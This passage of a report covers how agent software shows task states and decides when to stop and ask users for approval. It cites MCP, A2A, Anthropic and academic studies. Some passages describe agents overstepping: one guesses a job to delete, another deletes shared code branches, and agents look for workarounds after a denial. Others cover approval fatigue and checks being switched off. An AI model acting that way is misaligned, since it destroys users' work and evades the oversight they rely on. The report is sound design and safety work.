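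Neither standard describes the bakery owner's run exactly. In the Model Context Protocol, a task currently covers one tool call, such as submitting a payment, and the owner's run might contain dozens of calls. An A2A task is closer to a whole run, but one run may include several such tasks given to other agents. The harness therefore has to infer the run's state from the protocol states.

### How a change of state reaches the user

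A display can show a change only after hearing about it. The two standards offer three ways to do this between them.

| Method | What the user can learn | When | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling: the user's software asks for the state at intervals | The state at the last check | Half an interval late on average | A short-lived state can come and go between checks |
| Streaming: the agent's server sends changes over an open connection | Each change, and partial results | Almost at once, while the connection lasts | The user's software may miss changes when the connection drops |
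| Push notification: the server sends a message to a web address registered in advance | Usually that the run has ended or needs something | Soon after the change, even if the user has closed the page | The message may arrive twice or not at all |

Users won't mind the delay if the software checks for status changes every five seconds, but they may mind if it checks every ten minutes to reduce network traffic. This repeated checking, called polling, is the default in the Model Context Protocol. Servers can suggest how often to check and may also offer to send changes as they happen.

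Streaming suits a user who is watching. If the connection breaks, the 2025 A2A documentation lets each provider decide whether to resend the updates that the user's software missed, so the software should fetch the current state after reconnecting, before it displays anything. A stream can also close when nothing has gone wrong. Corti, a company whose agents do work such as drafting clinical notes, explains in its *Task lifecycle* documentation that the stream closes whenever a task needs input or authorisation. Software that takes a closed stream to mean "finished" would tell the user that the run had ended when it was waiting for their response.

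The A2A documentation recommends push notifications for runs that last minutes, hours or days. These go to the product's server, which then has to forward them to the owner's phone. Ghumare advises developers to expect duplicates, so the product should recognise repeated messages to avoid alerting the owner twice about the same delivery address.

A2A's default setting can also leave the user with no information. Unless the developer changes it, the call that starts a task returns nothing until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, where the call may time out. The owner could then see an error message while the agent is still buying bags.

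Whichever method the product uses, the display should distinguish "the agent is working" from "the agent was working at last contact". If the connection fails at 14:22, the label should change to "No contact since 14:22. The agent was comparing prices and may still be working."

### Where protocol states mislead users

The protocols define states for software, so a product that copies those states onto the screen will sometimes mislead people. Suppose the agent tries to pay and the payment tool reports that the bank has declined the card. In the 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, that call counts as "failed". The protocol's programming reference, *Enum McpTaskStatus*, confirms that "failed" included errors reported by a tool.

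In the 2026 version, the same call counts as "completed", because the specification of the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol's own request-and-reply system. A declined card still produces a valid reply, and a separate marker in the result shows that the tool reported an error. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes this as a clearer separation between the two kinds of error.

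That is a reasonable choice for programmers, who can now tell a broken connection from a declined card. But a display that checks only the status, and shows a green tick for "completed", would now present the declined card as a success, whereas the old version would have led it to show a failure. The product also has to read the error marker. Even if the marker shows an error, the product shouldn't call the whole run a failure, because the agent may be able to pay another way.

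Cancellation is misleading in both versions, but in opposite directions. Suppose the owner clicks "Cancel" one second before the shop takes the payment. Under the 2025 rules, the server should try to stop the work and must mark the task as cancelled before replying. The task stays "cancelled" even if the work then finishes, so the owner could see "Cancelled" even though $380 has left the account.

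Under the 2026 rules, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the task, which may go on to "completed". The overview page for the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes the cancelled state as "not always honored". This version is more accurate about what a cancellation request does, but it also lets the user's software stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the request. A product that did so would never detect the payment.

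A display can avoid both problems with an intermediate state. After the click, it shows "Stopping" while the system keeps checking for the outcome, then either "Stopped before payment. Nothing ordered" or "Too late to stop: the agent paid shop C $380 at 14:03." Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so even after a successful cancellation the display should list the actions that still stand.

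In a third example, Corti's documentation describes two interfaces for connecting to its agents. One reports all the states, but the other, a REST interface, reports both "authorisation required" and "rejected" as "failed" and gives the details in a message. A clinician who only needs to sign in to a records system could see "Failed" and start the whole job again. According to Ghumare, A2A requires its interfaces to be functionally equivalent. A product using the REST interface has to get the real state from the message, so the other interface is a better choice for developers who can use either.

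"Input required" can mislead too, because the input may not need to come from a person. The Model Context Protocol lets the user's software pass some requests to a model, and the product shouldn't notify the owner about those. An unanswered request also reappears at every check. A product that polls every five seconds would receive the same question 120 times in ten minutes, so the specification advises removing duplicates. If the owner has answered only one of the agent's two questions, the task may remain in "input required", so "1 of 2 answered" is a better label than an unchanged request.

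### From protocol states to labels people can use

A label should show who has to act next. The table below translates the protocol states into labels that do this and adds some states that the protocols lack. It is a starting point for design, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Protocol state | Label for the user | What the user should do | Notify? | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
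| Submitted | "Waiting to start" | Nothing | No | The label changes to "Stalled" after an unusually long wait |
| Working | "Working: comparing prices" | Nothing, or stop the run | No | The agent carries on |
| Input required, from the user | "Needs your answer: which address?" | Answer | Yes, with reminders | The run ends at a stated time and keeps its work |
| Authorisation required | "Needs you to sign in to shop C" | Sign in | Yes, with reminders | The same |
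| Completed, with an error in the result | "Could not pay: card declined" | Choose another card | Only if the agent can't solve it | The order stays unpaid |
| Completed, with no check of the result | "Finished, not checked" | Check the items listed | Once | The result stays marked as unchecked |
| Completed, with a check by someone or something named | "Finished: total matches the shop's receipt" | Read the result | Once | Nothing changes |
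| Failed | "Stopped by an error at step 12" | Try again or get help | Yes | The finished work stays available |
| Rejected | "Not done: your account is out of credit" | Fix the stated reason or go elsewhere | Yes | Nothing further happens |
| None (the user has asked to cancel) | "Stopping" | Wait for the outcome | No | The software keeps checking |
| Cancelled | "Stopped. Nothing ordered" | Review any actions that still stand | If someone else cancelled it | Nothing further happens |
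| Unspecified, or no contact | "Status unknown since 14:22" | Check before starting again | If it lasts | The software keeps trying to reconnect |
| Working, but with no sign of progress | "Stalled since 14:12" | Wait, retry or stop | If it lasts | The agent retries, then stops and keeps its work |
| Working or input required, from someone else | "Waiting for shop C to confirm stock" | Nothing, or contact the shop | If the reply is late | The agent tries another shop or asks the user |

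To show "Stalled", the product has to detect stalls itself, since the protocol state of a frozen task can remain "working". The label shouldn't present the task as failed.

"Waiting for shop C" means that neither the owner nor the agent can move the work forward. The protocol status for this might be "working", which wrongly suggests activity, or "input required", which wrongly suggests that the owner has something to do. Naming the shop also lets the owner help, since they may know that shop C never answers email but always picks up the phone.

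"Finished, not checked" will be the accurate label for most runs. Some designers will want to hide it on routine jobs, which is reasonable for a draft email, where the user sees the whole result anyway, but not for an order in which step 34 adds a subscription the user could easily miss.

The last column needs a decision for every state in which the run waits for someone. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows*, an engineering blog post, recommends a time limit for each step, after which the task fails or goes to another person, because endless waits clog the system. The server may also have its own limit. In Vaswani's demonstration, it could discard a task five minutes after creating it, so an owner who replied later could be answering a question about a task that no longer existed.

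When the system asks the user a question, it should include the deadline and what it will do if the user hasn't answered by then: "If you haven't answered by 16:00, I'll stop without ordering and save the list of shops." The system should never treat silence as approval to pay.

Nielsen's schedule of reminders suits the states where the user must act. A change back to "working" needs no notification, because the user has usually just caused it by answering. If a colleague answers first, the product should withdraw the notification from everyone else's phone.

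### Several agents at once

Suppose the owner now has five agents running, and each spends 10% of its time waiting for an answer. If the waits are independent, at least one agent is waiting 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten agents, this rises to 65%. A single red badge would be on so often that the owner would learn to ignore it, so the summary should give counts and name the waiting agent, such as "4 working, 1 needs you: cake boxes."

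The same rule applies when one agent splits a job among several others. If three are working and one needs a password, "Working" describes most of the job but hides the only thing the owner can act on. The label for the whole run should show the password request first, followed by a note that the other work is continuing.

The display should also list the agents that need the user first, with the longest wait at the top. A2A 1.0 added a way to list tasks and filter them by state, which a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation says makes an operations console possible. However, the list comes sorted by last update. If the newest updates are at the top, an agent that has been waiting for an hour will appear below the busy ones because nothing has happened to it.

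The Model Context Protocol, by contrast, removed its task list in 2026. Vaswani explains that the list could reveal one user's tasks to another unless the server tied it to the right person, which became harder once the protocol stopped keeping sessions. A product built on this version has to store the identifiers of its own tasks. If it loses them in a crash, the tasks may keep running without appearing on anyone's screen.

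Questions from several agents can also arrive together. The engineering blog post suggests that the software between the user and the agents could combine them into one prompt. This reduces interruptions, but each question should keep its own answer button. With a single "Approve all" button, users would give a $900 annual contract as little attention as a $12 delivery upgrade.

### Displays that everyone can read

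Many status displays use a green dot for working and an amber or red one for waiting, but these look similar to people who can't distinguish the colours. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, prohibit using colour alone to convey information. A written label solves this, and icons with different shapes help people scan a long list. The label also helps people who have turned off animation on their devices, because they may see a spinner that doesn't move.

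Blind users may use a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud. It won't necessarily announce a label that changes elsewhere on the page. The guidelines require developers to mark status messages in the code so that screen readers can announce them without the user having to find them. Developers can choose between a polite announcement, which waits for a pause, and an assertive one, which interrupts.

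A polite announcement is right for "Finished" and for most questions. An assertive one is justified when a delay would make the user lose something, for instance if the shop will release the reserved bags in two minutes. Routine progress messages should stay silent unless the user asks for them. Otherwise, updates every five seconds would keep interrupting whatever else the user was trying to read.

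### Testing the display

The most direct way to test a display is to show it to people for about two seconds, hide it, and ask who has to act next: the user, the agent, someone else or nobody. The second question is whether the agent has already taken the action shown, such as making a payment. The test should include pairs that are easy to confuse, like a proposed order and a receipt for the same amount. It should also use the smallest version of the display, because many people will see only a phone notification or a browser tab. The Commission that investigated the Strasbourg crash criticised cockpit displays that showed modes in small letters and digits, which pilots had to look at directly and decode.

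Designers should count the answers separately for each state, since an average can hide a dangerous confusion. Suppose the display shows "Working" in nine cases out of ten and "Needs your answer" in the rest. If people recognise the first 99% of the time and the second 70% of the time, the average is 96%, even though they misread "Needs your answer" three times in ten. Small tests also leave a lot of doubt. If 57 of 60 people read a state correctly, the true rate could plausibly be between 86% and 98%.

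The other measure is how long a question waits unseen, which a team can take from a real product's records:

1. Record when the agent asks the question.
2. Record when it first appears on a screen the user is actively using. A background tab doesn't count.
3. Record when the user answers.
4. Report the time from asking to seeing separately from the time from seeing to answering.

A long delay before the user sees a question points to a problem with notifications or labels, while a long delay afterward suggests that the question is hard to answer or that the user doesn't care much about it. The measured delay before seeing is somewhat too short, because people can have a question on the screen without noticing it.

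Besides the median time before users see the system's questions, the team should report the slowest cases and the share of questions that nobody saw. Suppose the system asks ten questions, and the user sees nine of them after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 15 and 50 minutes but never sees the tenth. If the unseen question counts as the longest wait, the median is only 3.5 minutes, even though one run lost 50 minutes and another never got its answer.

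Finally, the team should test the situations in which protocol states mislead. It can decline a test card, disconnect the network halfway through a run, let a sign-in expire, and press "Cancel" just before a payment. After each test, someone who doesn't know what the team did should be able to tell from the display alone whether the agent is still acting, whether it has spent any money, and whether it needs them to do something.

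## Deciding when the system should stop and ask

If the bakery's agent stops to ask a question, the owner loses a little time, but if it carries on and guesses wrong, the owner may lose $380. A designer has to decide which steps are worth stopping for and what to show the user at each stop.

### Four ways to involve the user

| Form | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Do the bags have to be safe for food?" | The request lacks something that only the user knows |
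| Choice between plans | "Shop C charges $380 and delivers on Friday. Shop B charges $300 and needs five weeks. Which do you prefer?" | Several routes would meet the request |
| Approval prompt | "Pay shop C $380 for 2,000 bags?" | The agent is about to take one specific action that could do harm |
| Report after the fact | "I saved the list of shops in your documents folder." | The user can easily undo the action but should know about it |

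The first three put the run into the "input required" state unless the agent has other work to do in the meantime.

Designers often use an approval prompt when the user needs a clarifying question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and it set about deleting the shared copies, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In the first case, the user would probably have approved a prompt to delete a job with a plausible name, but the question "Which of these two jobs do you mean?" would have revealed that the agent was guessing.

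### When a question is worth its cost

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) treated asking as one option among several, each with an expected value. His program LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, asked the user if it was between that threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above the higher one.

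A simple rule in the same tradition covers an agent that already has a task. The agent should ask when d × p × L is greater than c + w, where:

- p is the chance that the agent is wrong
- L is the cost of the error
- d is the chance that the user catches the error when asked
- c is the cost of interrupting the user
- w is the cost of waiting for the answer

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If the system proceeds, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss is c + w for the interruption and delay, plus (1 − d) × p × L for the errors the user misses. Asking therefore has the lower expected loss when the loss it prevents, d × p × L, is greater than c + w.

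Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, an interruption takes one minute of the owner's time, and waiting for the answer takes five. Asking is then worthwhile only if it saves more than six minutes on average.

| Cost of the error (L) | Chance the user catches it (d) | Expected saving (d × p × L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.9 | 2.7 minutes | Proceed |
| 600 minutes | 0.9 | 27 minutes | Ask |
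| 600 minutes | 0.14 | 4.2 minutes | Asking costs more than it saves |

If the owner is attentive and a mistake would waste ten hours, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds about 1.1% (6 / (0.9 × 600)).

The last row needs care. Taken literally, the rule says to proceed, but proceeding has an expected cost of 30 minutes, against 31.8 for asking. Both are bad, because an approval from someone who isn't paying attention protects very little. The designer should look for a third option:

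- A clearer prompt could raise d. At 0.5, asking would cost 21 minutes in total.
- A spending limit or a shop with free returns would lower L.
- If the agent can do other work while it waits, w falls to nearly zero, and even the inattentive check is worth its one minute.
- The agent could fill the basket and leave the payment to the owner. If paying takes the owner ten minutes, that is a third of the expected cost of letting the agent proceed.

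The rule also leaves out the good actions that users refuse by mistake. If the owner wrongly refuses one good order in ten, and each of these refusals wastes half an hour, the average time lost by asking rises by almost three minutes (0.95 × 0.1 × 30).

These numbers are all hard to know. An agent may estimate its own chance of error poorly, so a team should take p from past runs where it can. Horvitz points out that designers or users can also set the thresholds without calculating anything. For the bakery, the rule might be "ask before any payment above $50".

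How disruptive an interruption is also varies through the day. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in another task. He measured how long people spent on an email before turning to the scheduling tool and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted how long it waited before offering help. An agent can't see whether the owner is busy kneading dough, but it can hold a question that isn't urgent and ask it together with the next one.

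### How carefully people review requests

In practice, d depends on how many requests the user has already seen, although it looks like a fixed property of the user in the rule. After many requests, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is called *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little about how carefully they review, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably requests for small changes, so they don't show that people catch dangerous plans, but they do suggest that people read the plans.

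A controlled test gives better evidence about attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what was presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

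Under the rule, that decline greatly raises the threshold for asking. With the same p, c and w as before, asking a user who catches 17% of errors is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than about 12 hours. For a user who catches 5%, the threshold is 40 hours. Every unnecessary prompt therefore takes a minute of the user's time and also makes them a worse judge of the next one.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, which benefits from fewer interruptions, and it published the results to justify a new default under which Claude Code asks for approval much less often. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. People might be more careful with their own projects, though they would also be in more of a hurry. Even allowing for moderate bias, a catch rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is too low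 for routine approvals to count as a strong safeguard. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In the same data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge, typically because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files.

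Approval fatigue is another reason not to treat acceptance as a sign that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

### What agents ask, and when users step in

Permission prompts come from the software around the model, but the model can also stop on its own. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic classified the reasons for these stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

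| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Choices and clarifications together make up nearly half of the stops, more than four times the share of approvals. A designer who perfects the approval prompt but leaves questions to a plain text box has therefore improved the less frequent kind of stop.

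Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is roughly consistent with the rule, since Claude has more chances to be wrong on harder tasks. But Anthropic concedes that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The counts don't show whether this is happening, and they rely on Claude's own classifications.

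People supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each action beforehand and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

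The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". This scepticism has some merit. Someone who has approved every action has less reason to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat after a switch to automatic approval even if the user watched no more closely than before. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed. Anthropic itself has said that the analyses AI labs publish often address the labs' own questions, and that outside researchers may have others.

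### What people want to be asked about

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send email. After each of five tasks, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 |
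| Recommend one of three internships | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 |
| Check which file is ready to submit | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected when OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still expected it to pause before sending. The submission check had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work, but it got the lowest rating. The agent only named the file, so the student could still check before submitting.

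The file search's score of 2.85 is close to the middle of the scale, so the researchers overstate the result when they say that students who wanted a gate before the email wanted no interruption during the search. The students also did the tasks in the same order, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways: it was irreversible, another person saw it, and that person was a professor. The gap is still large enough to support a preview before any message leaves the user's account. For the owner's agent, that would cover emails to suppliers but not visits to their websites.

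Students also wanted to hear about small actions afterwards. Eight of the 20 were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule file in their folder. One sentence in the final report would have been enough to tell them, without the nuisance of an approval prompt.

Long projects call for a different arrangement, because nobody can list every action in advance. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals at one company to write instructions for a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. Seven of them gave the AI explicit conditions for checking in, partly because they expected it to "steamroll right ahead", as one put it. The conditions were of several kinds:

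- A researcher planning a literature review told the AI to wait for approval of the search criteria before it started searching.
- A designer wanted a daily briefing on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. If it was uncertain, it was to get in touch at once.
- An engineer wanted a document with findings and prototypes, updated every 24 hours.

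For a human colleague, one participant simply wrote that they would check in at the next meeting, two weeks away.

Nobody ran these instructions, so the study shows what experienced users ask for but not which conditions work. Petridis and colleagues propose that the system suggest likely milestones and ambiguities before it starts and let the user pick the ones worth a check-in. They also suggest that an agent prepare for either answer while it waits for a reply. In their example, the open question is whether to include unpublished papers in a literature review, so the agent drafts one outline with them and one without. This reduces the time lost to waiting and probably makes the question easier to answer.

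### Rules that users set in advance

A product could spare people repeated questions by letting them answer once. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. Another saw only the actions that an automated review referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

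| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules got fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they also blocked less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. Users in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They also didn't reliably save time, counting the time they spent setting the rules.

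Yan measured whether an action was part of the task, not whether it did harm, and some people may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people are protected by the rules they write. A designer could make the rules more decisive by offering limits instead of categories. Replacing "ask before spending," which settles none of the owner's cases, with "Spend up to $50 without asking, never more than $400" would settle most of them.

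### Wording the request

Better wording can raise d without adding prompts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient was approved and the file name was harmless, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

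| What the prompt showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved safe requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

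Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of going from a log to a stated consequence is less certain. The adjusted difference was a 7.9-point reduction, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Participants saw far more unsafe requests than a normal user would, which probably kept them alert, so catch rates in real use are likely to be lower.

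Between the first row and the last, d rises from 0.45 to 0.76. For a ten-hour mistake with a 5% chance of happening, that increase saves about nine minutes on average and adds 17 seconds of reading time.

A request for approval should cover six things, in roughly this order:

1. **Action.** State what will happen, to what and for how much. The software should take this from the exact call it is about to make, since the model may paraphrase it wrongly.
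2. **Reason.** Give the agent's reason next to the user's own instruction, in the user's words, so that any mismatch is visible.
3. **Consequence.** Describe the result, including what follows from earlier steps, with a link to the evidence. If something is unknown, say so.
4. **Reversibility.** Say whether the user can undo the action, until when and at what cost.
5. **Options.** Offer at least one real alternative to yes, and make clear what the agent will do after a no.
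6. **Default.** Say what will happen if nobody answers, and by when.

Here is a poor prompt from the bakery's agent, with invented details:

> The agent wants to run submit_order (basket 4417, plan M1). Allow? Yes / Always / No

The owner has no way of knowing that "plan M1" is a monthly subscription. The same fault appears in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, where a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but saying yes authorises whatever code the file contains. A repaired version might read:

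> Should I pay shop C $380 today and $380 every month for 2,000 paper bags?
>
> You asked for "one order under $400". Shop C offers the $380 price only to subscribers. A single order costs $410.
>
> A year of deliveries would cost $4,560. You can cancel future months at any time, but the shop won't refund today's payment.
>
> Subscribe for $380 a month / Buy once for $410, over your budget / Don't buy from shop C, and show me other shops
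>
> If you haven't answered by 16:00, I'll order nothing and save the basket.

Writing the request out properly has changed it from an approval to a choice between plans. A yes-or-no question about the basket would have hidden this choice, which matters because the owner never wanted a subscription.

Three details are easy to get wrong. An approval should apply only to the action shown, so if the price rises to $395 before the agent pays, the software has to ask again. A refusal should cover the aim as well as the method, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents look for another path after a denial. An owner who refuses a subscription at shop C doesn't want the agent to take one out at shop D. "Always" needs a visible limit. A rule such as "Always allow single orders from shop C under $50" is much harder to misunderstand. In Anthropic's August data, 43% of active command-line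 users had created rules that were practically equivalent to allowing any command, and some of them probably didn't know it.

### Many approvals or a few larger checkpoints

One argument for frequent approval is that a plan can't anticipate everything. Shop C's subscription appears only at the checkout, long after the owner has approved the plan to buy there. Asking at that moment gives the owner a chance to prevent the harm instead of reading about it in a report afterwards. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action blocked the most unrequested ones, and the 18 decisions took them about two and a half minutes in total. Approving each step may also teach a newcomer what the agent tends to do, which they would need to know before trusting it with more.

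The evidence on attention weighs against this. Yan's participants saw 18 plainly worded prompts in about 11 minutes, and seven deserved a second look. A coding agent can produce hundreds of prompts, almost all of them for actions with nothing wrong. People then catch few of the dangerous ones, and some switch the prompts off, which leaves them with no check. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether they can step in effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but its data on testers suggest the same. The AI Act's postponed oversight duties also centre on being able to step in.

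Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has moved in the same direction. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that about 7% of chats in Cursor's new mode are interrupted at least once, whereas some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't show how large the improvement was, because one is a share of chats and the other a share of actions, and neither measures how many harmful actions went through.

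Asking the user to approve fewer actions helps only if the software picks out enough of the dangerous ones. Suppose a run contains one dangerous action among a hundred. If the user has to approve all hundred and catches 14% of dangerous requests, the chance of stopping it is 14%. If the software asks about only five actions, suppose the user is less tired and catches 60% of the dangerous ones among them, about the share of unrequested actions that Yan's first group blocked. If the software picks out the dangerous action 80% of the time, the chance of stopping it is then 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Asking about five actions remains safer than asking about all hundred as long as the software picks out more than about 23% of dangerous actions (0.14 / 0.6).

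Some stopping points are easy to choose, because the code that marks risky steps in a finished log can also flag them before they run. In Anthropic's February study, Claude judged only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls to be irreversible, so a run of 200 actions would contain one or two on average. That is few enough for the system to stop before each one, and also once at the start to go over the plan and ask any clarifying questions.

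For most runs, the agent should settle what the user wants before it starts, ask again before doing anything that the user can't undo, that other people will see, or that goes beyond the request, and report the rest afterwards. A new user or a new kind of task justifies asking for approval more often, until enough results have been checked to show where the agent goes wrong.

Like the rules for marking a log, rules about when to stop can miss kinds of harm that nobody foresaw. The invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' example would pass a filter that looked only at the recipient. A team can look for such gaps by planting harmful requests in test runs and counting separately how many the software lets through without asking and how many the user then approves. Better rules about when to stop should reduce the first number, and better or fewer prompts should reduce the second.
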